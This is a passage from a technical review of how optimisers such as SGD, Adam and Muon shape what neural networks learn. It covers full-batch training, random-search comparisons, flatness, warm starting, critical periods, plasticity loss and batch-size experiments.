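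They also weakened the penalty, by taking $n$ small steps of size $\alpha$ on each minibatch before moving to the next. To first order, this is the same as one step of size $n\alpha$, with the same random noise. But the penalty in SGD arises because no minibatch comes before itself, and with repeated steps a minibatch does come before itself. Most of the missing terms return, and the remaining penalty is

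$$\frac{\alpha}{4m}\sum_k\|\nabla C_k\|^2$$

For the same total step $n\alpha$, repeating each minibatch 16 times therefore makes the penalty 16 times weaker. In a larger Wide-ResNet (16 layers, each four times as wide), the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with ordinary SGD to 88.8% with 16 repeats, even though the repeats gave the network 16 times as many updates. Accuracy still fell with more repeats when Smith and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs separately for each number of repeats $n$.

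This is good evidence against the idea, common at the time, that SGD's advantage comes from the amount of random noise in its steps. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because training with more repeats becomes unstable at a smaller $\alpha$, and Smith and colleagues leave open whether oscillations near the point of instability also contribute to SGD's good results.

More recent work on starting weights fits the idea of a penalty that acts throughout training. Das and colleagues had found that test accuracy under SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 depended heavily on the scale of the starting weights. With batches of 16, raising the learning rate to 0.1 reduced the spread in accuracy from 22.8 to 4.5 percentage points. With batches of 128, the same change still left a spread of 8.1 points. They propose measuring training time by

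$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\eta_k$ the learning rate at step $k$. Each step adds the strength of the variance penalty, which is proportional to $\eta/b$, multiplied by the step size $\eta$. On this scale, the curves for five batch sizes roughly coincide. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights was more effective still: at a learning rate of 0.01, it cut the spread to 0.3 points for both batch sizes.

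### Training without minibatches

If random sampling is essential to SGD's success, a network trained on the full dataset at every step should do worse however carefully one tunes it. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, set out to find a counterexample. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at once. With the settings that work for SGD it did badly, so they changed the training in stages:

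| Training method | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many epochs, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| SGD's penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

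Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length, which limits how far the weights move in one step. It made full-batch training more stable, although it did not completely remove the sudden jumps in loss. The penalty is the one from the modified loss for SGD. To compute it, Geiping and colleagues divided the training images into fixed blocks and penalised the squared gradient of each block. The last method in the table therefore keeps the effect that the theory attributes to minibatches but does not sample them. (These runs still altered the images at random. With a fixed set of ten altered copies of each image and no randomness left in training, full-batch accuracy was 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD.)

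About 18 of the 20 percentage points in accuracy between full-batch training and SGD were lost because full-batch training made too few updates and was unstable, not because it lacked the penalty. After clipping, its training loss was close to SGD's, but it still misclassified about 6% of the validation images, compared with about 4% for SGD. Implicit bias should explain only the remaining gap, which the penalty closed. Doubling the learning rate without adding the penalty slightly reduced accuracy.

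In one control experiment, adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradients left accuracy at 79% or lower, so noise alone is a poor substitute for minibatches. In another, adding the penalty to ordinary SGD made no significant difference, as one would expect if SGD's implicit bias already had enough of the same effect.

The experiment shows that good results don't require random sampling, but it supports the claim that the optimiser's bias matters. It suggests that sampling is one way to produce a useful penalty, and that engineers can produce the same penalty in other ways. It is less certain that SGD gets its last two percentage points of accuracy from this penalty, because Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that their learning rates are too large for the theory to guarantee the effect, and two methods can reach 95.7% for different reasons.

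Removing minibatches does not remove implicit bias, either. Full-batch descent with large steps still has the limit on sharpness that Cohen and colleagues described.

### Choosing weights without gradients

The most radical way to test the optimiser's role is to train without gradient descent. In 2020, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared eleven gradient methods with two methods that don't use gradients, training an image network called VGG13 with each. With all thirteen, the network did far better on new images than a linear model. The paper attributed most of this to the shape of the loss, which depends on the network and the data, while accepting that the optimisers differed.

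Drawing the weights at random goes further. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function $f$. If we keep drawing until a network fits the training set $S$, the probability of ending up with a particular fitting function is

$$P(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\ \text{fits}\ S}P(g)}$$

This procedure has no bias from an optimiser, so any preference for one fitting function over another comes from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

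Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared this distribution with what SGD finds. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 1.9 million weights, and learned to distinguish odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images. They trained it a million times with SGD, stopping each run as soon as the network fitted the training set. They identified each trained network by its answers on 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ possible functions.

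Drawing random weights until a network fitted 10,000 images was infeasible, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives the exact distribution of functions for networks with infinitely wide layers. The average test error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD. The two methods also tended to give the same functions with similar probabilities, usually within a factor of ten, and a few dozen functions made up 90% of each method's results. Results with other networks and optimisers, including Adam on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), were broadly similar.

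Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the "first order" explanation of why networks generalise, and that the choice of optimiser has "second order" effects. The agreement between the two methods may be less surprising than the figure of $10^{30}$ suggests. They found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole function follows closely from how often the network gets each of the 100 images wrong. The two methods therefore agree largely because both tend to misclassify the same images.

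In one comparison, gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps had a test error of 1.69%, similar to SGD's, but it never produced the functions that made up about a third of SGD's results. The step size may be the cause, but Mingard and colleagues did not establish this.

The results of Das and colleagues make it harder to explain everything by the distribution of random functions. In networks like theirs, the scale of the starting weights should have little effect on which label a random network gives an image, so that distribution should be about the same at every scale. But test accuracy after training at a low learning rate differed between scales. Even the lowest accuracy, 58.6%, was still far better than guessing among ten classes, so the results are compatible with the first-order claim.

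### The dispute over random search

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks with random search and other methods that need no gradients. They first trained tiny networks to fit 11 examples while getting five test examples wrong, which showed that some weights fit the training data but generalise badly. Ordinary SGD did not find such solutions. But with few training examples, the methods without gradients reached about the same test accuracy as SGD. They argued that good solutions fill much more of the space of weights than bad ones, so almost any search will find a good one.

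Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a problem with the SGD runs. They used LeNet, an early convolutional network, with six filters in its first layer and 16 in its second. The task was to tell zeros from sevens using 16 MNIST training images. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks that classified all 16 images correctly.

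Chiang and colleagues started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With those starting weights, Peleg and Hein found an average test accuracy of 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random search. But such weights make the network's outputs so large that once it classifies the training examples correctly, the loss is almost zero, the gradients are tiny, and training practically stops. With the usual smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Random search did not improve, because rescaling a layer's weights in a ReLU network without bias terms does not change the predicted class.

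Running SGD from the networks that random search had found improved their test accuracy in almost every case, even though they already classified every training image correctly. This is probably the most direct evidence in the dispute, since the architecture and training data stay the same and only the SGD training is added. The gain seems to come from a larger margin, as the max-margin theorems would suggest.

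These results partly support both sides. Random search was right 82.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so a network can generalise to a fair extent without a gradient-based optimiser. But SGD made nearly four-fifths fewer errors than random search.

Peleg and Hein further separated the influence of the optimiser from that of the architecture by changing the size of the network. They used LeNet, a plain fully connected network and a small ResNet on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Making the networks wider improved SGD's test accuracy but left random search's about the same, so they credit the gain to SGD. Making the networks deeper lowered random search's accuracy, while SGD's either fell too or stayed level. They attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, and do not claim that depth hurts when there is plenty of data.

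Chiang and colleagues compared networks at equal loss, after dividing each network's output by the product of its layers' norms, and concluded that width helps random search as well. Peleg and Hein object that this product is a poor measure of how steeply the output changes with the input, and that its error depends on width. When they divided by an estimate of that steepness instead, the trend reversed. A result that depends so much on the normalisation is hard to trust either way, and Peleg and Hein sensibly base their conclusions on plain test accuracy.

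### Why random search stays small

A function that labels images at random in a two-class problem fits 16 examples once in 65,536 attempts on average. Fitting 32 examples takes about 4.3 billion attempts. The odds for a real network are somewhat different, but the number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of examples. Peleg and Hein used at most a few dozen examples. Fitting CIFAR-10 or a language model's training text this way is infeasible.

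The small training sets limit what these experiments can establish. With 16 examples, a great many functions fit, so the optimiser can have a large effect on which one is learned. It can have much less effect with the 10,000 examples that Mingard and colleagues used, which may be why SGD had no advantage there. Checking this with real random search would take too much computation. The Gaussian process avoids that problem, but Peleg and Hein object that it assumes infinite width, which practical networks do not have.

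Theory can cover larger networks but has not settled the matter either. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies random search in matrix factorisation. It proves that random search generalises worse as the factors get wider and can be strictly inferior to gradient descent. With more factors, random search generalises better, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found for depth in image networks.

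Madhow and Wang come closer to the view of Chiang and colleagues. Suppose that a small ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data, and that we draw a random network of width $W$ and depth $D$ from those that fit $n$ examples. They prove that, with high probability, its error rate is at most of the order

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

ignoring logarithms. The proof counts the ways of building the small network into the large one. There are so many, even allowing every weight to vary slightly, that they take up far more of the weight space than the fitting networks that generalise badly.

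For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the product $wdWD$ is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The bound therefore becomes useful with far fewer examples than weights. It still grows with $W$, so it cannot explain why SGD does better in wider networks. It also does not rule out that SGD beats a random draw, which Madhow and Wang say nobody could feasibly carry out.

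### Does flatness cause good generalisation?

In many accounts of implicit bias, optimisers do well because they find flat solutions. Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that large batches led to sharper minima and worse test results than small ones. Later researchers, whose work Geiping and colleagues review, narrowed the gap in test accuracy by tuning the large-batch runs better.

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected that raw sharpness can't determine how well a solution generalises, because rescaling the weights can make sharpness almost as large as one likes without changing any output. In the two-factor model with output $abx$, for example, the solutions $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(a, b) = (10, 0.1)$ compute the same function and so have the same test error, but their sharpness, $a^2 + b^2$, is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second.

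One response is to measure how fast the loss rises when each weight moves by a given fraction of its own size. In these relative units, the curvatures along $a$ and $b$ are both $a^2b^2$, which equals 1 at every solution, and the sharpness is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Scale-invariant measures like this resolve the objection, but showing that low values lead to good generalisation still requires evidence.

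The evidence linking flatness to generalisation is mixed. Geiping and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues, in which measures based on flatness looked the most promising for predicting generalisation. Peleg and Hein consider the relevance of the link unclear and cite a 2023 re-examination by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Even a reliable correlation might not be causal, because the learning rate and batch size affect both flatness and test accuracy.

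Experiments that intervene on the loss are more informative, but they have not isolated the effect of flatness on accuracy. In Geiping and colleagues' full-batch runs, adding SGD's penalty raised accuracy and made the loss around the solution visibly flatter. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat minima, gave no significant gain in the same project. The penalty acts on the gradients of blocks of images, so it may improve accuracy in some other way and produce flatness as a side effect.

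In mathematical results, whether the flattest solutions generalise also depends on details of the network. When a certain two-layer ReLU network learns the XOR of two inputs, all of its flattest solutions generalise. If each unit in the first layer also has an adjustable constant added to its input, at least one of the flattest solutions fails on every unseen example.

The rescaling objection is much weaker when training continues on later data, because in this model the effect of a small gradient step is proportional to the raw sharpness. A scale-invariant measure would be the same for (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but a step on a new example changes the output of the second solution about fifty times as much as that of the first.

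### Nearly equal error, different functions

Networks with similar test accuracy can also differ in ways that matter immediately. In a recent example from finance, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (*Same Error, Different Function*, 2026) trained networks to predict the next day's volatility (how much a price moves) for shares in the S&P 500. They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, trained each combination 13 times, and tested the trained networks on 564,795 held-out observations.

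Statistical tests detected no difference in average error for 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations. This does not show that the errors are equal. When Cortesi and colleagues tested for equality within a stated tolerance, only 45 pairs passed at the widest tolerance they tried. The networks were also not especially good at the task, since a simple linear formula had a lower error than any of them.

The comparisons isolated the optimiser's effect on the predictions by using networks with the same architecture, starting weights and order of data. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeating the training with the same optimiser did. The exception was the comparison of Adam with Muon in a Transformer. Across the matched comparisons, the predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed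 by less than 0.7% of it.

In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, Adam's solutions relied more on the most recent days than Muon's, which gave more weight to earlier days. When Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to choose portfolios, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% between portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns.

This supports the claim that optimisers reach different solutions at nearly the same loss, and does so more directly than a comparison of accuracies can. It does not show that the update rules alone cause the difference, because Cortesi and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each combination, and some of the difference may come from this explicit penalty.

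## Experiments on networks trained on one dataset after another

A direct way to measure the effect of earlier training is to train a network on one dataset and then another, and compare it with a fresh network trained only on the second. The best-known experiments of this kind used small networks and date from 2017 to 2024. In many of them, the network with earlier training did worse. Few were designed to study implicit bias, and most used the same optimiser in every phase, so the harm from earlier training is much better established than the optimiser's role in it.

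### Warm starting

When new data arrive, continuing from the old weights (warm starting) seems cheaper than training a new network on everything. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested whether it costs accuracy. They trained a network to convergence on a random half of the training images and then on all of them. For comparison, they trained the same network on all the images from random weights. The warm-started networks fitted the training data just as well, but most were worse on new images. Validation accuracy, in per cent, was:

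| Network and images | SGD, fresh | SGD, warm | Adam, fresh | Adam, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 18.2 | 15.5 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | 89.4 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Three-layer network, SVHN | 76.5 | 75.4 | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 40.5 | 39.6 | 33.8 | 33.3 |

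Both halves of the data came from the same collection, so warm starting can do harm even when the kind of data stays the same. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, lost very little. In linear regression, warm starting does no harm, because gradient descent ends at the solution nearest the original starting point, with or without the first phase of training.

The size of the loss differed between SGD and Adam, but neither consistently had the smaller one. For the ResNet, the loss was smaller with Adam than with SGD on CIFAR-10 but larger on CIFAR-100. Both optimisers used a learning rate of 0.001, which is very low for SGD, so even the fresh networks differed widely between the two.

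Ash and Adams also varied the learning rate and batch size separately in each phase. Some warm-started networks then matched networks trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with the weights from the first phase. These settings seem to have closed the gap by erasing the effects of the first phase. Training on half the data for a few epochs was enough to cause a gap, and penalties on the weights did not remove it.

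Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, changes every weight before the new phase begins:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + \text{small random noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

After the first phase, the old images produce tiny gradients because the network already fits them, while the new images produce large ones. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident, so the old images contribute to the gradient again. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$, where $0 < \lambda < 1$, multiplies the outputs by $\lambda^L$ without changing the predicted class. For example, with three layers, two classes and $\lambda = 0.6$, if the correct class's output exceeds the other's by 10, shrinking reduces the gap to 2.16 and raises the error signal from that image from about 0.00005 to 0.1.

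When Ash and Adams supplied CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time, shrinking the weights with $\lambda = 0.6$ gave the same accuracy as starting from scratch and took much less training. They attribute this to the balanced gradients. That is plausible, but the method also moves the weights back towards their original size, which may contribute to the result.

These results are compatible with the success of pretraining. In experiments that trained a ResNet on one image collection and then on part of another, the first phase often helped if the second dataset was small. With more data in the second phase, training from scratch was often better.

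### Critical periods

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, had already found that a temporary defect in the training data could do lasting harm to a network's accuracy. They blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again, and trained a convolutional network on the blurred images. They then trained it on the sharp images for another 160 epochs. If the blur had lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as that of a network trained without blur.

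Timing mattered as well as duration. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm when it started around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it came late in training. Upside-down images and permuted labels caused no lasting harm. Replacing the images with pure noise did less damage than blurring them, presumably because the blurred images wrongly taught the network that fine detail does not exist.

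The critical period was similar with Adam and SGD. More weight decay made it longer and less sharply defined, and deeper networks were impaired more. The critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, so it was not just a result of update steps having become too small by the time training switched to sharp images. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods in networks that multiply layers together without ReLUs, so inactive ReLUs can't be the general explanation.

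Achille and colleagues connect the timing to Fisher information, the proxy for curvature mentioned earlier. Fisher information rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. After a long period of training on blurred images, the top layer held most of this information, and it still did when training continued on sharp images. This evidence is fairly detailed but correlational.

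### Long sequences of tasks

Warm starting involves two phases of training, but Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a single convolutional network on thousands of tasks in sequence. Each task was to distinguish two classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network trained on 1,200 images per task for 250 epochs, using SGD with momentum. Test accuracy on the early tasks reached 88%. By the 2,000th task, the network did about as well as a linear model, or worse, at every learning rate shown.

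In a milder test, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on five CIFAR-100 classes, then ten, and so on up to 100, keeping all the old images in the training set. Earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after 40 classes, and at 100 classes the network's accuracy was 5% below that of one retrained from scratch.

They also trained a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its own actions. The robot's performance collapsed even when its surroundings stayed the same. The data it learned from still changed as its behaviour changed.

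Penalising large weights preserved plasticity in many cases, and shrink and perturb also helped. Continual backpropagation was the most reliable remedy. It occasionally gives the least-used units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that replacing them hardly changes the network's output. In the last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

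*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) proposed a gentler kind of reset. At the end of each task, the method raises any singular value of a weight matrix below 0.5 to 0.5 and lowers any above 2 to 2. On five image problems, this preserved plasticity better than six other methods, including shrink and perturb. Full resets also kept the network able to learn, but did badly on problems too hard to solve within one task, because they erased everything the network had learned.

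### Adam's out-of-date averages

The optimiser itself can cause a network to lose plasticity. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to memorise random labels for MNIST images, then reshuffled the labels and continued training. With default settings, Adam soon diverged and left most of the ReLUs saturated, although a fresh network could solve the same task perfectly.

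At the end of a task the gradients are close to zero, and so are both of Adam's running averages. When the labels change, the gradients jump. The average in the numerator catches up within a few dozen steps, but the average of squared gradients in the divisor takes about a thousand. If a gradient jumps from almost zero to a constant value, the $n$th step after the change, as a multiple of the learning rate, is

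$$\frac{1 - 0.9^n}{\sqrt{1 - 0.999^n}}$$

This is 3.2 on the first step, peaks at 6.6 on the twelfth, and is still 3.2 on the hundredth. If both averages have a decay rate of 0.9, the value never exceeds 1. Lyle and colleagues prevented the divergence by making the divisor's average decay faster and increasing the stability constant.

Even with Adam, out-of-date averages cannot fully explain why earlier training harms later learning. Ash and Adams supplied images 1,000 at a time and reset Adam's averages for each new batch, but warm starting still lowered accuracy. In the robot experiments of Dohare and colleagues, specially tuned Adam settings made the failure less severe but did not stop it.

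This effect also differs from implicit bias in the usual sense. The averages are not part of the weights, so they do not indicate which solution the first phase reached. Starting fine-tuning with new averages avoids the problem.

### Inactive units and growing weights

A ReLU that outputs zero for every input passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. Dohare and colleagues found that these units became more common as plasticity fell, and that continual backpropagation prevented both the build-up of inactive units and the loss of plasticity. The optimiser can contribute, since changing Adam's settings kept most of the units active in the experiment with reshuffled labels.

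But Lyle and colleagues also found networks that lost plasticity without saturated units. They trained 128 reinforcement-learning agents and checked whether inactive units, large weights or low rank correlated with lost plasticity. Each correlation changed sign from one set of tasks to another. They conclude that none of these can be the cause, which goes a little too far, because a factor can matter in some networks and not in others. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) found several independent mechanisms, so plasticity can still be lost through one when another is blocked.

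Weight growth slows learning most clearly in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by $c$ leaves the output unchanged and divides the gradient by $c$. If the weights double, the relative change from an SGD step falls to a quarter. The relative change from an Adam step only halves, because Adam's step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient.

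Without normalisation, Adam can be the slower optimiser. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) cites the suggestion that Adam makes large weights hard to change because its steps are bounded. At a learning rate of 0.001, moving a weight from 10 to zero takes roughly 10,000 steps.

Dohare and colleagues found that Adam, dropout and normalisation all increased the loss of plasticity, but Lyle and colleagues, using different tasks, found one form of normalisation to be among the best remedies. In Dohare and colleagues' robot experiments, weights grew steadily under both default and tuned Adam, yet the tuned version did better, which makes it doubtful that weight growth explains Adam's effect.

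### Curvature and uneven singular values

Lyle and colleagues tested whether gradient training itself makes a network harder to train by running two copies from the same random weights. One followed a gradient-based optimiser on changing targets, and the other took random steps of exactly the same length. The largest curvatures, measured on a new task, grew much faster in the first copy, and gradients from different inputs began to conflict. This is good evidence that the direction of the updates matters, but it doesn't establish that SGD, Adam and Muon differ, because the comparison was with random movement.

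Other researchers describe the problem as a loss of curvature. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) found that networks lose curved directions as they lose plasticity. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues) reports that most of the useful curvature has already vanished when a new task begins, before learning fails.

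The two descriptions are compatible if a few curvatures grow while many others shrink. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, gradient descent is stable only with a learning rate below 0.02. Each step then removes less than 0.02% of the error in the flatter direction.

Kastner and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the weight matrices. A layer multiplies the gradients it passes back by its singular values, so a signal along a direction with singular value 0.01 reaches earlier layers at a hundredth of its strength. To test whether this causes slow learning, they varied how many singular values equalled 1 at initialisation, setting the rest near zero and keeping the overall size of each matrix fixed. Networks with fewer large singular values took longer to fit MNIST. Their theorem for a two-layer linear network gives a much milder slowdown, growing with the logarithm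 of the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values.

Muon's updates have roughly equal singular values, which might help when a network is trained on one dataset after another. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) compared it with AdamW on sequences of tasks, training adapters (small matrices added to a fixed model). For future work, the paper proposes a more precise test using two optimisers, one that evens out the singular values but lets the step size vary, and one that fixes the step size but leaves the singular values uneven.

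Few other studies compare optimisers directly, and not all of them found a large effect. *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (2026) found that a pattern governed by the learning rate times the number of steps persisted under minibatch SGD, momentum and Adam. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) used Adam throughout because earlier work had linked it to loss of plasticity, and preserved plasticity by changing the activation functions instead.

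### How long the starting point matters

The warm-started networks that matched networks trained from scratch had lost most traces of their first training phase. Das and colleagues varied the scale of the random starting weights to study how quickly such traces fade. At a learning rate of 0.001, test accuracy depended strongly on that scale with SGD but depended little on it with Adam, AdamW and Muon.

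Weight decay does not explain the difference, because Adam had none and its accuracy varied no more than AdamW's. Larger batches prolonged the influence of the starting point even for Adam, whose spread in accuracy rose from 1.6 percentage points at a batch size of 16 to 5.3 at 256.

For SGD, Das and colleagues measured training time by the sum of squared learning rates divided by the batch size. They propose similar sums for a weight penalty of strength $\lambda$ and for Adam, where $\eta_k$ is again the learning rate at step $k$:

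$$\text{Weight penalty: } \lambda\sum_k\eta_k \qquad \text{Adam: } \sum_k\eta_k$$

With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, the sum for SGD is about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and only 0.012 after 5,000. Adam's sum is about 90 after 300 epochs. When SGD used a learning rate of 0.01, a weight penalty with a sum of 0.94 left a spread of 17.4 points, and a stronger penalty with a sum of 4.7 left a spread of less than one point.

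The theory is weakest for Adam. In the two-factor model, Adam does not keep $a^2 - b^2$ constant as gradient flow does, but this does not show that it removes the influence of the starting values. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, raises two positive factors by equal amounts while their product is too small, so $a - b$ stays constant and the starting values still affect the result. The experiments are better evidence that Adam removes this influence.

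Forgetting the scale of random weights is also different from forgetting earlier data. Ash and Adams used Adam with the same learning rate and batches of 128, and their warm-started ResNet still lost 3.6 points on CIFAR-10. This comparison is rough because the networks differed. Das and colleagues attribute the memory to the whole training recipe rather than to the optimiser alone, and they did not test language models.

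### Why language models may behave differently

Plasticity loss appears most reliably when a network has to overwrite its old answers, as it does when labels are reshuffled. Fine-tuning text, by contrast, usually shares its vocabulary, grammar and many of its facts with the pretraining text. The tasks in these experiments also change abruptly, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually.

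However, early training can do lasting harm even when the earlier data resemble the later data. Early training on blurred photographs did lasting harm, although they have much in common with sharp ones, while early training on permuted labels did not.

Language models also go through few phases, and Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. Lyle and colleagues found that wider networks lost less plasticity, but no width prevented the loss entirely. Unlike language models, most of the networks also trained on the same data for many epochs. That difference may matter less, because Dohare and colleagues saw plasticity fall over hundreds of versions of MNIST even when the network saw each image only once per task. They considered a systematic study of language models too expensive.

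These results are probably most relevant to the reinforcement learning part of language-model training, because the model's changing behaviour supplies the data. Even there, comparing the model with a randomly initialised network is of little practical use, since nobody would fine-tune a language model from random weights. To isolate implicit bias, an experimenter would have to pretrain two models to the same loss with different optimisers, then give both the same later training. Work on overtrained language models comes closer to that comparison.

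## Experiments with a single pass over the data

Most of the image networks in the last two sections saw each training image many times. A network can then overfit to the peculiarities of its training set, and the bias from minibatches can discourage this. A language model in pretraining has much less opportunity to overfit, because it usually sees each piece of text about once. Every minibatch is new, so on average its gradient equals the gradient of the loss on the whole distribution the text comes from.

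Cattaneo and Shigida note that training for several epochs is increasingly useful because high-quality text is limited, and that parts of fine-tuning already repeat their data. But large pretraining runs have often used one pass over the data or less. If minibatch noise improves the resulting models, it must do so other than by preventing overfitting.

### Batch size with and without repeated data

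Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether small batches still have an advantage when the data do not repeat. They trained three networks, each in a single-pass version and a version that repeated a small dataset:

| Network | Single-pass data | Repeated data | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of these images | SGD with momentum |
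| ConvNext-T, a newer convolutional network | ImageNet | 128,000 ImageNet images | AdamW |
| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights | C4, a large collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of C4 | Adam |

The ImageNet version is only an imitation of single-pass training, since the network went through the images ten times with random crops and flips.

Vyas and colleagues compared the networks after equal numbers of updates. With repeated data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first, but their loss then levelled off and small batches overtook them. In single-pass training, larger batches had the lower loss throughout training on all three datasets.

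After the same number of updates, a run with batches eight times as large has also seen eight times as much data. In single-pass training, the effect of less noise can't be separated from the effect of more data, because a larger batch reduces noise by using more fresh examples. The comparison therefore shows only that any benefit from the noise is smaller than the harm it does. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of images seen, larger batches did worse, with or without repetition. They attribute the single-pass advantage of small batches to computation, because smaller batches allow more updates on the same amount of data.

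### The golden path

Large batches could do better per update for two reasons. The noise from small batches might send training into a worse region that it can't leave, which Vyas and colleagues call a fork in the road. Or all the runs might follow roughly the route that gradient descent would take without noise, with the noisy runs wandering around it. They call this route the golden path and the second explanation the golden path hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, reducing the noise midway through a run should soon bring its loss onto the curve of a run that had low noise from the start, and the two networks should come to compute similar functions.

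To test the prediction about loss, they trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 updates, 60% of the run, and then switched to batches of 512 without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a model trained with 512 throughout, shifted later by a fixed number of updates. The pattern was similar at other switching times and on the image datasets. When they switched from 512 to 64 instead, the loss jumped and then followed the small-batch curve, again with a shift.

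Reducing the noise did not take the loss below that of the large-batch run, as it should have if the small-batch phase had found a better region. This is stronger evidence than the comparison at equal updates, because both runs have the same noise level when their losses are compared.

Vyas and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a quadratic loss with random noise of constant size. In that case, the average weights are exactly those of noiseless gradient descent, and the noise only adds to the expected loss. Real minibatches can break the assumption of constant noise even when every loss is quadratic. In the earlier example with minibatch losses $\tfrac32(\omega-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\omega+1)^2$, SGD settled at 0.541 on average instead of 0.5. If training then switches to full-batch steps with the same learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the remaining displacement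 by 0.8, so ten steps reduce it from 0.041 to about 0.004. Sampling noise can thus bias the weights, but the bias nearly disappears soon after the noise stops, at least where the loss has only one minimum.

### Comparing the learned functions

Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also measured how far apart the predictions were. They used total variation distance, which for two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

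$$\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i - q_i|$$

If one model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance between their predictions is 0.1. The researchers averaged this distance over test examples and compared models at equal loss.

In the CIFAR-5m experiment, the batch size rose from 32 to 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 updates. In the C4 experiment, it rose from 64 to 512. Soon after the switch, the distance between the switched model and a model trained with large batches throughout was almost the same as the distance between two large-batch models with different random seeds. A model that stayed on small batches remained further from the large-batch model. The CIFAR-5m result also held when all the runs started from identical weights, which left sampling noise as the only source of difference.

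The baseline is the variation between seeds, since two large-batch runs with different seeds also disagree to some extent. An early phase of small batches did not measurably increase that disagreement. Vyas and colleagues measured it on examples from the training distribution, so an average over them could hide differences on rare or unusual inputs.

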